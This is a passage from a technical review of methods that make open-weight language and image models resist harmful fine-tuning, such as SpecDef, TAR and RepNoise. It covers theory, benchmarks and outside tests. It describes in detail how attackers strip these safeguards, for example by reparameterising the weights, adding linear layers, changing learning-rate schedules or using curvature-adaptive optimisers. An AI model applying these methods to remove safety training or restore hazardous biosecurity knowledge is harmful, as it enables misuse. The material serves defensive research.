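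The main theorem connects curvature to a single weight matrix $B$. For the Hessian $H$ and any indices $r$ and $s$,

$$\sigma_1(H) \ge c_{rs}\,\sigma_1(B), \qquad c_{rs} = \sigma_r(A)\,\sigma_s(C)\cos\varphi_r\cos\psi_s.$$

The proof uses one block of the Hessian, containing the second derivatives for a pair of layers. The Hessian's largest singular value is at least that of any block. If the block is a product $ABC$, where $A$ and $C$ depend on the data and the other layers, a large $\sigma_1(B)$ makes the block large. The cosines measure how well the directions that $B$ stretches most line up with those that $A$ and $C$ pass on. $\sigma_r(A)$ is the $r$-th largest singular value of $A$, and the strongest bound comes from the $r$ and $s$ that make $c_{rs}$ largest.

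For example, a three-layer linear network with one weight per layer computes $f = c\,b\,a\,x$, where $x$ is the input. The second derivative of $f$ with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$, so doubling the middle weight $b$ doubles this entry of the Hessian.

The theorem requires a block with this product structure, which Rosati and colleagues derive for simple versions of the usual network types, including self-attention. If the directions are orthogonal, a cosine is zero and the bound is useless. The proof covers the curvature of the network's output and carries over to the loss only while the model is still far from fitting the attacker's data. In tests on tiny three-layer networks, raising $\sigma_1(B)$ from 1 to 5,000 raised the Hessian's largest singular value from 1.5 to 3,518 on average. The bound rose from 0.3 to 1,470.

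### Enlarging and compensating

Enlarging singular values on its own would wreck the model, so SpecDef cancels the effect in an added layer:

1. The defender selects some weight matrices. The main language-model experiments used five, chosen at random.
2. In each matrix $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, the defender multiplies the 25 largest singular values by a factor $\alpha$, which gives $W' = U\tilde\Sigma V^\top$.
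3. The defender inserts a layer after $W'$ with the matrix $C = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top$, which shrinks the same directions by $\alpha$.

Since $U^\top U$ is the identity,

$$CW' = U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top U\tilde\Sigma V^\top = U\Sigma V^\top = W.$$

The model's outputs therefore stay the same apart from rounding errors. Rosati and colleagues use the term spectral reparameterisation for any change to a model that raises the Hessian's largest singular value to a chosen level while barely altering the outputs.

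Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1. With $\alpha = 10{,}000$, SpecDef turns it into a weight of 10,000 followed by a compensating weight of 0.0001. One Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ can move the compensating weight to 0.00011, which changes the output by 10%. The same step on the original weight would have changed the output by 0.001%. Adam's rescaling of gradients doesn't prevent this, because the learning rate largely determines how far each weight moves. At a rate of $10^{-9}$ the compensating weight would be safe to train, but the rest of the network would hardly train.

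In this example, the curvature rises in the Hessian block for the compensating layer and an earlier one. The paper's proof that SpecDef raises curvature uses a different block, in which $W'$ and $C$ appear together. Their product never changes, so that block cannot account for the increase. But the numerical test on small networks uses a block that grows, so the error affects the written proof more than the method.

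SpecDef treats ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, in under 15 seconds. BECON took 5.7 hours on a model a third of that size. The defender has to choose $\alpha$, and Rosati and colleagues suggest starting from the reciprocal of the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns, then adjusting it with test attacks. Many language models stop learning below about $10^{-6}$, which suggests starting with an $\alpha$ of around a million.

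SpecDef does very well on two conditions in the 2024 immunization checklist, stability and generalisation to unseen harmful data. Its stability follows from the algebra, and it generalises because it uses no harmful data. But it fails the optional condition of trainability, because a hospital adapting the model to medical notes would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

### Relearning hazardous knowledge

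For the main test, Rosati and colleagues took a Llama-3.1-8B model from which the unlearning method ELM had removed biosecurity knowledge. The model scored 20.4% on held-out WMDP questions. They fine-tuned all its weights on other WMDP biosecurity questions for up to 510 steps, stopping early if accuracy passed 60% or the model collapsed.

Collapse here means that perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss, so doubling it raises the loss by 0.69. Rosati and colleagues count collapse as a successful defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a working model. The table gives final accuracy and number of steps, both averaged over three random seeds.

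| Learning rate | No SpecDef | SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 1,000 | SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 61.6%, 120 steps | 42.4%, 176 steps | 20.4%, 13 steps |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 64.4%, 33 steps | 27.8%, 26 steps | 22.4%, 10 steps |
| $8\times10^{-6}$ | 63.7%, 26 steps | 26.7%, 20 steps | 21.6%, 10 steps |
| $10^{-5}$ | 65.8%, 26 steps | 24.3%, 16 steps | 21.7%, 10 steps |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 65.1%, 33 steps | 21.8%, 10 steps | 19.0%, 10 steps |

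With $\alpha$ at 10,000, every run collapsed almost immediately. At 1,000, some runs survived at the lowest learning rate, and all the others collapsed.

The theory is about slow learning, but in the experiment the protected models mostly collapsed. The experiment tested no learning rate below $10^{-6}$ because at lower rates unprotected models did not reach the target within 510 steps. But SpecDef makes a model's outputs more sensitive to each step, so a protected model might still learn at those lower rates. The results show that the usual learning rates stop working, but not how long an attack would take at a rate low enough to avoid collapse.

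Before any attack, scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by no more than a point, even with $\alpha$ at one billion.

### When a small multiplier helps the attacker

SpecDef can speed up an attack if $\alpha$ is too low. High curvature comes with large gradients, so the model learns faster as long as the steps don't diverge.

This happened when Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful BeaverTails answers. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to give harmful answers more than 60% of the time. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, the runs stopped after an average of 13 steps with a harmful score of 61.7%, and only some had collapsed. The others had apparently become harmful about twenty times sooner than without the defence, though the classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful, so this count may be too high. Every run collapsed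 at all five learning rates only when $\alpha$ was one million, with final harmful scores below 5%.

The effect was clearer on a model already protected with RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, its harmful score was 9.8% after 2,597 steps of harmful fine-tuning. With SpecDef added at $\alpha = 1{,}000$, the score reached 70.5% in 40 steps and no run collapsed. Rosati and colleagues suggest that RepNoise works partly by lowering curvature, which SpecDef then raises again.

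Results were similar for GPT-OSS-20B under LoRA attacks. Without SpecDef, the attack needed 193 to 580 steps, depending on the learning rate. With $\alpha$ at 1,000 and the lowest of the three learning rates, the harmful score reached 67% after 16 steps, although at least one run collapsed. With $\alpha$ at 10,000, all runs collapsed at all three rates.

### Image models and other optimisers

Rosati and colleagues also tested SpecDef on a version of Stable Diffusion from which another method had erased nudity. After 50 epochs of LoRA fine-tuning, a detector found 311 instances of nudity in images from the unprotected model and 128 with IMMA. With SpecDef at $\alpha = 10{,}000$ it found none, but this required deforming at least 25 of the 48 matrices tested. With only five matrices deformed, it found 271 instances at the same $\alpha$ and 420 at $\alpha = 100$, which is more than with no defence.

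The complete absence of nudity may only mean that the model had stopped producing recognisable pictures. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, the strongest settings produced only black images after fine-tuning. This collapse would be just as complete if an artist trained the model on her own drawings.

An attacker might try to cancel the added curvature with an optimiser that adapts to it. The team tested three, again on the unlearned Llama model. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each parameter and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon evens out the singular values of each update. Every Sophia run collapsed at $\alpha = 1{,}000$. AdaHessian did somewhat better, but all its runs collapsed at $\alpha = 10{,}000$.

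Muon was the most effective. At $\alpha = 1{,}000$ and its highest learning rate, it restored accuracy to 62% in 140 steps, compared with 316 without SpecDef. At $\alpha = 100{,}000$, all Muon runs collapsed, with accuracy between 33% and 40%. Since the model started at 20.4%, even these runs recovered some of the knowledge.

### What an informed attacker has to pay

The attacks so far treat the protected model as an ordinary one. Two theorems concern an attacker who knows how the defence works.

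The first identifies which defences are vulnerable. It assumes bounded inputs, and activation functions that, like their first two derivatives, do not amplify their inputs much. Under these conditions, a spectral reparameterisation can raise the Hessian's largest singular value without limit only by changing the weight matrices, because nothing else in the network can grow indefinitely. Rosati and colleagues extend this to common architectures under further technical assumptions.

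The second theorem gives the cost of undoing such a defence. Take a network with $n$ weight matrices, and let $M$ be the largest singular value among them. An attacker who adds at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers can reduce the largest singular value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

while keeping the outputs the same. The model becomes roughly $k$ times as large. Suppose fine-tuning works again once the largest singular value is down to 100. The attacker then needs $k = 2$ if $M$ is ten thousand, $k = 3$ if it is a million and $k = 4$ if it is a hundred million. Each time the defender makes the singular values a hundred times larger, the attacker's model grows by only one more multiple of its original size.

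The team tried this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small open model whose refusals normally disappear within 10 fine-tuning steps. They deformed all its layers, which increased its size from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Restoring fast training then took about 4 times as many parameters as this enlarged model for $\alpha = 100{,}000$, 6 times as many for one million and 10 times as many for ten million. The paper also reports a total of 4.99 billion parameters for the last case, which is only 5.7 times 876 million, so one of these figures is probably wrong. Memory use rose from 1.63 GB to 9.30 GB, and each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Even the largest attack would fit on a consumer graphics card.

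These figures overstate the protection that SpecDef itself provides. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the added layers can reverse the change, and they did not try to hide the layers. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra effort of reversing such changes at close to zero. The linear increase in model size would matter only for a version of the defence that an attacker could not recognise or reverse.

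The 2025 version of SpecDef trains the high curvature into the weights, which might make it harder to reverse. But this requires the defender to use an optimiser to find weights that resist optimisation, which Sakamoto and colleagues call self-defeating. They tried to increase the curvature of a small digit-recognition network this way while preserving its outputs, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run came close to the curvature that simply rescaling the weights achieves without changing the outputs. The network had only two layers and the penalty was a rough proxy for difficulty of fine-tuning, so the result is at best suggestive evidence about language models.

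Attackers can also use output-preserving changes against defences unrelated to SpecDef. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with 6.9 billion parameters, one of which was pretrained on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. Under one fixed attack, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attacker's training questions, and the unfiltered one 68.9%. A rescaling that required one pass over some of the weights, with no data or training, raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model slower to learn than the filtered one. On questions outside the training set, though, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the original unfiltered model 60.0%, so filtering may still have had some effect.

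The limit theorems cover only methods that raise curvature and keep the model's outputs the same, though Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method that works by prolonging harmful training is open to the same attack. The theorems don't cover TAR and BECON, which also change what the model predicts on harmful text and try to create plateaus there. For methods that lower curvature, Rosati and colleagues rely on separate arguments and experiments, and they consider these methods even easier to defeat.

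### Safety without an adversary, security with one

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two settings for such a defence. In what they call the safety regime, nobody is trying to break the defence. A company might accidentally weaken a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service, or a training process might happen to reward unsafe behaviour. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skills and budgets want to remove the safeguards.

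They recommend convergence-rate control only for the safety regime. In the security regime, they expect it to deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state seeking help with weapons. They suggest exploring conventional computer security protections instead, such as hardware that verifies what software it is running, or encryption that permits only certain computations.

The case for the safety regime is weaker than it sounds. SpecDef protects the customer-service company from an accident by stopping it from fine-tuning the model at all. This gives the company a reason to remove the protection, which takes almost no resources according to Sakamoto and colleagues. SpecDef makes more sense for a developer that wants to publish a model for others to use but not fine-tune, and that keeps an unmodified copy for its own training.

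The 2025 workshop paper compares training locks to digital rights management, the technical locks on films, music and software. Skilled users often break those locks too, but many countries have laws against doing so. A training lock that is easy to break might therefore still have some legal force, though this would not help against attackers willing to break the law.

Sakamoto and colleagues propose DLR-Lock, which makes fine-tuning require more memory and does not depend on curvature. Fine-tuning normally stores many intermediate results that ordinary use of a model can discard. DLR-Lock replaces some of the model's blocks with deep stacks of narrow layers that compute almost the same function, so there is much more to store. They prove that this multiplies the resources needed for a simple attack, but the proof does not cover attackers who recompute the intermediate results instead of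 storing them. In its default form, DLR-Lock raised the perplexity of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text from 21.5 to 23.5. Longer preparation closed this gap. Like SpecDef, DLR-Lock also makes harmless fine-tuning harder.

### Slowing only harmful training

A more useful lock would raise the curvature only for harmful data. Rosati and colleagues proposed this in February as future work, and suggested linking particular kinds of data to particular singular values, as Zheng, Bai and colleagues had done for linear models. Later in 2026, members of the group released a follow-up, *Distribution-Specific Curvature Control with Finite-Sample Guarantees for Open-Weight Safety*. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues cite it as a way to change curvature while preserving a model's outputs, with convergence guarantees under specified assumptions about the attack.

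The follow-up aims to lift the block on harmless training, but that description isn't enough to tell whether it does so in practice. The overlap between harmful and harmless data, which already limits immunization in linear models, will probably be an obstacle here too. A selective lock would be much more convenient for ordinary users, but if it still worked by enlarging singular values, the limit theorems would still apply and it would be no harder for an informed attacker to undo.

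## How long the defences last when others test them

Defences usually look weaker when researchers other than their developers attack them. In a review of open-weight risks cited by Hossain and colleagues, Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training steps, while outside testers have found that the best methods last several hundred. Some tests from 2026 suggest that even the best methods fail sooner than that.

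### Small changes that broke TAR and RepNoise

In an influential outside test from December 2024, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google studied TAR, a meta-learning method, and RepNoise, a noise-based method. They attacked the developers' released models only by fine-tuning, which the developers claim both methods resist, and varied details of the original tests.

When RepNoise's developers tested it, they fine-tuned on the harmful examples in a fixed order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The developers' published scores fell within the range of the new results, but at two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat.

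They also repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the TAR paper, again five times each. In the original tests, two of these attacks left accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions near the level of guessing, and the third raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

The original RepNoise paper, *Representation Noising*, reports in an appendix that the defence held for three epochs with one random seed but failed after one epoch with another, at the same learning rate. The paper's main results use a single seed. Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a model with TAR resisted attacks better than one with no safeguard, but that the same attack could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another.

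Attacks on both defences also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training code with a widely used library.

Changing the learning-rate schedule was even more effective against TAR. In the original attacks, the first few steps produced very large gradients and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that these steps changed the weights enough to damage the model. With a gentler start, the loss fell smoothly towards zero and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

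Part of the high plateau that Tamirisa and colleagues observed with TAR may therefore have come from a broken model rather than a flat region that traps the attacker. Consistent with this, they remark that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model's general ability is the attacker's problem. But an attacker who knows that the first steps cause the damage can take smaller ones.

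Neither TAR nor RepNoise seems to have removed the harmful information. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text that its developers had used to preserve harmless knowledge, the model regained much of its accuracy on hazardous biology. After training on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful questions.

TAR's first biosecurity model had a weakness that could be exploited without any training. The model scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and let the model answer freely, it scored above 45%. The second version did not have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

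Qi and colleagues also criticise how the TAR paper summarised its results. The paper's original version averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset. Only two used LoRA, and both largely broke the defence. Such an average depends on how many variants of each attack the testers included.

### The developers' response

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that TAR's resistance at 1,000 fine-tuning steps depended on the order of the attack's examples. A random-seed bug in their data loader had hidden this, because the test attacks used only orders that had already appeared in TAR's training.

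After the model was retrained without the contaminated retain data, the loss stayed on its plateau for about 500 steps in all five runs of a 1,000-step attack, each with a different data order. The results varied after that. The retraining also fixed the weakness to chat formatting.

The runs that Qi and colleagues repeated do not contradict the narrower claim of 500 steps, because they lasted twice as long. Later tests showed that whether the claim holds still depends on the kind of attack.

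### TamperBench: searching for the worst attack

Qi and colleagues varied the attacks by hand, whereas Hossain and colleagues automated the search in TamperBench. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that did not reduce the model's capability beyond a set limit.

The main comparison covers nine kinds of attack and 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with defences, including TAR. For every model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1.

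TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 for the undefended model to 0.76. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended one. About eight percentage points of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

A model that has lost much of its knowledge will probably give vaguer harmful answers, which StrongREJECT scores lower, so some of the 0.12 may reflect lost ability rather than a stronger safeguard.

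Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Three of the seven represent methods compared here:

- TAR lowered the average score across malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the other two models.
- Booster's average stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
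- T-Vaccine, the layer-selecting version of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, yet their average harmfulness after attack was still at least 0.70.

These rebuilt versions used the default settings from the original papers, which might not suit every model. Hossain and colleagues therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Tuned Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, however, every version, tuned or default, still scored at least 0.82.

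The weak attack resembles what happens at a fine-tuning service when a few harmful examples slip into a customer's data. Booster was designed for that situation, so its good result on Qwen3-8B doesn't contradict its failure against an attacker who controls the whole training run.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

TamperBench compares the models that attacks produce, but not how harmfulness changes during an attack. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each run.

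The tests covered six defences. Vaccine, sharpness-aware unlearning and VAA belong to the perturbation family. VAA perturbs the weights and emphasises the safety examples on which the model currently does worst. Booster falls between perturbation and meta-learning. CTRAP and SDD aim to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. CTRAP trains the model to collapse after a simulated harmful step, and SDD trains it to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.

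Zloczower and colleagues applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta. They then fine-tuned every defended model with LoRA at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples, or 3,375 steps, and they scored the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520.

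Counting any rise above the released model's score as erosion of a defence sets a low bar, and the smallest rises hardly matter. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. In most defended runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first epoch, after about as much training as in the undefended model.

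VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, with harmfulness no higher than 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence alone lowered the model's average score on four tests of general ability from 0.664 to 0.425, so ordinary users would also have received a much weaker model. The attack at the highest learning rate lowered the score further, to 0.378.

Some other attacks also damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255. Most questions in these tests have about four options, so 0.255 is close to the score from guessing, and the attacker gained very little. With CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. The attacker got a harmful model that still worked reasonably well, although CTRAP was meant to make the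 model collapse.

Training can also restore ability that a defence removed. As Vaccine's protection eroded on Llama-2, its general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

The study is limited by its use of one dataset and a single random seed per run. Sharpness-aware unlearning was at a disadvantage because Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt it from removing biological knowledge to preventing harmful answers. They also note that VAA might fail on Zephyr if an attack ran longer than 3,375 steps.

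### The learning rate changes the result

The February 2026 paper that introduced SpecDef includes a broad comparison of earlier defences. Rosati and colleagues gave them the same relearning test as SpecDef, counting how many steps each model needed at each learning rate to exceed 60% accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

The table includes NPO, an ordinary unlearning method, with and without SAM. Deep Ignorance is a model by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who filtered text on hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. A dash means the team did not test that learning rate.

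| Defence | Accuracy before attack | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8% | – | – | over 510 | 126 |

Testing only at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ would overstate how well TAR resists fine-tuning. All four defences tested at that rate appeared to survive, and TAR looked especially strong, with accuracy of just 30.7% after 510 steps. At $10^{-5}$, the same TAR model relearned in 66 steps.

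That is far below the 500 steps for which TAR's developers reported a stable plateau. Rosati and colleagues attacked the model by training it on multiple-choice questions, while the developers mostly used biological text. Training on questions may make it easier to recover answers that the model still partly retains. But attackers can use such questions, so the 500-step result does not hold for fine-tuning in general.

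The result is also discouraging for sharpness-aware unlearning. At $10^{-5}$ the model took 43 steps to relearn, about twice as many as the undefended model. NPO without SAM took 40 steps, and the three-step difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. SAM had a clearer benefit in its developers' tests, where the attacker had only 20 to 60 texts.

The undefended model also started closer to the 60% target. It began at 48.2% and needed about 12 more percentage points to pass it, while TAR began at 29.0% and needed 31. Some of TAR's extra 46 steps may therefore reflect this larger gap instead of slower learning. Either way, an attacker would need almost no extra time or compute to run 46 more steps.

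Rosati and colleagues had a stake in this comparison because they were presenting SpecDef as an alternative. Their results are outside evidence on TAR and sharpness-aware unlearning, but not on SpecDef or RepNoise, which some of them had helped to develop.

### The same model can learn at different speeds

Of the earlier defences in this sweep, Deep Ignorance withstood the most fine-tuning steps. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data seems like a promising way to make a model resist tampering, because a model never trained on that text has nothing for fine-tuning to recover. But the number of steps a defence withstands also depends on how the weights represent what the model has learned.

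Suppose a model's output depends on two weights only through their product, $p = ab$. A gradient step changes $a$ by $-\eta L'(p)\,b$ and $b$ by $-\eta L'(p)\,a$. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the product therefore changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta\,(a^2+b^2)\,L'(p).$$

With $a = b = 1$, the sum in brackets is 2. With $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the product and the output are the same, but the sum is about 100, so the second version learns about 50 times as fast at first. Converting the second version to the first would slow learning by the same factor. Adam reduces this difference but does not remove it. If each weight moves by $\eta$, the product still changes about five times as fast in the second version.

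Attention layers in language models contain similar products. They compare two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and the comparisons stay the same if one set is multiplied by a number and the other is divided by it. Rosati and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in their October 2026 paper, where the filtered model was Deep Ignorance. They fine-tuned the original and rescaled versions on 1,173 WMDP questions for 293 steps, with three random orders, and measured accuracy every 25 steps.

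| Model | Median steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the model whose data was not filtered for hazardous text even looked more resistant than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues' results do not fully support their suggestion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the choice of weights is taken into account. On the training questions, the filtered model's original advantage was only 25 steps, the interval between two measurements. On the other questions, where its advantage was much larger, rescaling closed only about 60% of the gap.

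This test also used plain gradient descent at one learning rate, whereas the February sweep used AdamW. The test therefore doesn't show that rescaling would undo the filtered model's resistance in that sweep.

A smaller experiment produced a larger change. After Rosati and colleagues removed some of BERT-tiny's ability to classify news, the model took 280 steps to relearn the task, but a rescaled version took 25. Each result used the best of three learning rates, which was the highest for both versions, so trying higher rates might have narrowed the difference. The comparison also used only one random seed.

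### What a number of steps can measure

A step count measures how one set of weights responds to one training procedure. It does not directly measure how much hazardous knowledge the model has lost or how much work every possible attacker would need to do.

Rosati and colleagues express part of this limit mathematically. Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of steps that a given attack needs from weights $\theta$, and let $G$ be a set of rewrites $T_g$ that leave the model's outputs unchanged. Suppose someone offers a guaranteed minimum $B$ based on a property that these rewrites also leave unchanged, such as the model's accuracy or the information in its outputs. Then

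$$B \le \inf_{g\in G}\tau\big(T_g(\theta)\big).$$

A defence can guarantee at most as many training steps as the fastest-learning version of the model needs. If an attacker can easily find that version, slow learning from the released weights offers little assurance. The guarantee could still be useful if every version learned slowly, but nobody has shown this for the defences tested here.

Step counts are also hard to compare across studies because the amount of data per step varies. The attack by Zloczower and colleagues ran for 3,375 steps of eight examples each, or 27,000 examples. The TAR attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for 1,000 steps, but with 32 or 64 texts per step, so they processed 32,000 or 64,000 texts.

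A more useful test would fix the attacker's resources and what the attacker can change, then search for the most harmful model that still works. Qi and colleagues draw an analogy with safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. TamperBench comes closest to this approach for language models, although its limit of 40 trials per attack is low for a determined attacker.

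### Methods that outsiders have not tested

None of these outside tests includes AntiDote, Patcher, Antibody, BECON, SpecDef or MLAC, although TAR's developers tried their own adaptation of MLAC on Llama 3. The evidence is therefore strongest for TAR, Booster and the perturbation methods, while the main curvature methods for language models have not been independently tested.

BECON appeared in November 2026, so others have had little time to test it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* includes one check of the kind Qi and colleagues recommend. Across three seeds at a raised learning rate, BECON's harmful score stayed between 32.9% and 34.3%, while RepNoise's ranged from 9.6% to 46.2%. BECON's results are therefore unlikely to depend on a lucky seed, but this is little evidence of how it would perform against other optimisers, other data or longer attacks.

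Booster's results give some reason for caution about BECON. In BECON's own tests, the two methods performed almost equally when the attacker trained only on harmful data, and Booster offered little protection when Hossain, Zloczower and their colleagues ran attacks of that kind. BECON could still do better than Booster, especially in a fine-tuning service, where its advantage was larger.

In the developers' own tests, Patcher's protection weakened greatly at a higher learning rate and under LoRA. A search like TamperBench's would try both, so the protection may weaken there too.

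## What the three families share and where they part

MLAC came first, but only the meta-learning family builds on its method. Perturbation and curvature methods share MLAC's aim, but according to their papers, their techniques come from adversarial training and optimisation theory.

### Where each method came from

Tamirisa and colleagues cite MLAC as the earlier meta-learning approach for BERT-style models and as the source of the negated loss they reject. They present TAR's outer loss as new because it differs from the loss the attacker lowers. TAR therefore builds directly on MLAC, keeping its two loops but changing the objective.

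Vaccine instead uses a min-max objective, which Huang and colleagues compare to SAM and to the fast gradient sign method, an early way of altering images to fool a classifier. They considered meta-learning but rejected it, reasoning that the provider would need the customer's data before the customer had uploaded any. This is less of a problem for MLAC, because the defender can simulate attacks with its own harmful data. Huang's group later did this in Booster.

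The curvature methods begin with IMMA, though it more closely resembles MLAC. Zheng and Yeh contrast IMMA with meta-learning methods such as MAML, which searches for starting weights that adapt well, whereas IMMA searches for weights that adapt badly. MLAC also reverses MAML. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* keeps IMMA's goal but replaces its two loops with penalties on the condition number. The penalty that lowers this number comes from earlier work, and the paper adds a counterpart that raises it.

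SpecDef starts from standard results on how curvature limits gradient descent. Rosati and colleagues cite the MLAC work when they count a collapsed model as a successful defence, so there they take a scoring rule from it rather than an algorithm.

### The premises they share

In all three families, the developer acts once, before release. In a 2023 version of the MLAC paper, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed export controls, licences and restricted access, and argued that developers should expect model weights to become generally accessible eventually. Meta had restricted access to its Llama model, for example, but the weights leaked online. Henderson and colleagues therefore wanted a last layer of defence in the weights. Tamirisa and colleagues add a legal reason, since tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Acting once also saves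 money in a fine-tuning service, because one round of defensive training covers every later customer.

Henderson and colleagues argue that restricting access to a model works only if every developer of a comparable model does the same, because attackers can switch to whichever model is open. This argument also applies to their own proposal, since an attacker has no reason to break a protected model if an equally capable unprotected one is available. These defences would matter most for a model well ahead of other open models, or if most developers adopted them.

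All three families also protect a model by changing the weights from which an attacker starts training. Zheng and Yeh contrast immunization, where whoever releases the model does the work, with tools that each artist must use to alter their images so that models learn badly from them. But an attacker doesn't have to start from the developer's weights, as the rescaling experiments with filtered models showed.

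Finally, all three families assume that a defence should increase the resources an attacker needs while keeping the model useful. Henderson and colleagues list these resources as compute, data and talent. However, only one attacker needs them, because anyone who removes a safeguard can post the resulting model online for others to download for free. This probably weakens the case for protecting refusals, which many people want to remove, more than the case for keeping narrow hazardous knowledge out of a model, since fewer people would publish a model with that knowledge restored.

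Hindering only harmful fine-tuning is also harder than hindering all fine-tuning. In the house-price experiment in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, training only to raise the harmful task's condition number multiplied it by 90, but also multiplied the harmless task's by 72. The full method, which protects the harmless task, multiplied the harmful task's condition number by only 19.

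### What one harmful step gains

The expansion that describes one simulated step in MLAC also shows how the families' objectives differ. With $g$ the gradient of the harmful loss and $H$ its Hessian, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers that loss by about

$$\eta\,\|g\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,g^\top H g.$$

The first term is the decrease in loss expected from the slope alone, and the second is the amount by which curvature reduces that decrease. For a one-parameter quadratic loss with curvature 1, at a distance of 1 from the minimum, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. With $\eta = 0.1$, the step lowers the loss by $0.1 - 0.005 = 0.095$.

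A defender can make this step fail by making the bowl wider or narrower. All three cases below start with a loss of 0.5.

| Bowl | Curvature | Distance | Gradient | Effect of one step at $\eta = 0.1$ | Learning rate that restores the drop of 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | Loss falls by 0.095 | 0.1 |
| Stretched | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | Loss falls by 0.001 | 10 |
| Squeezed | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | Loss rises by 40 | 0.001 |

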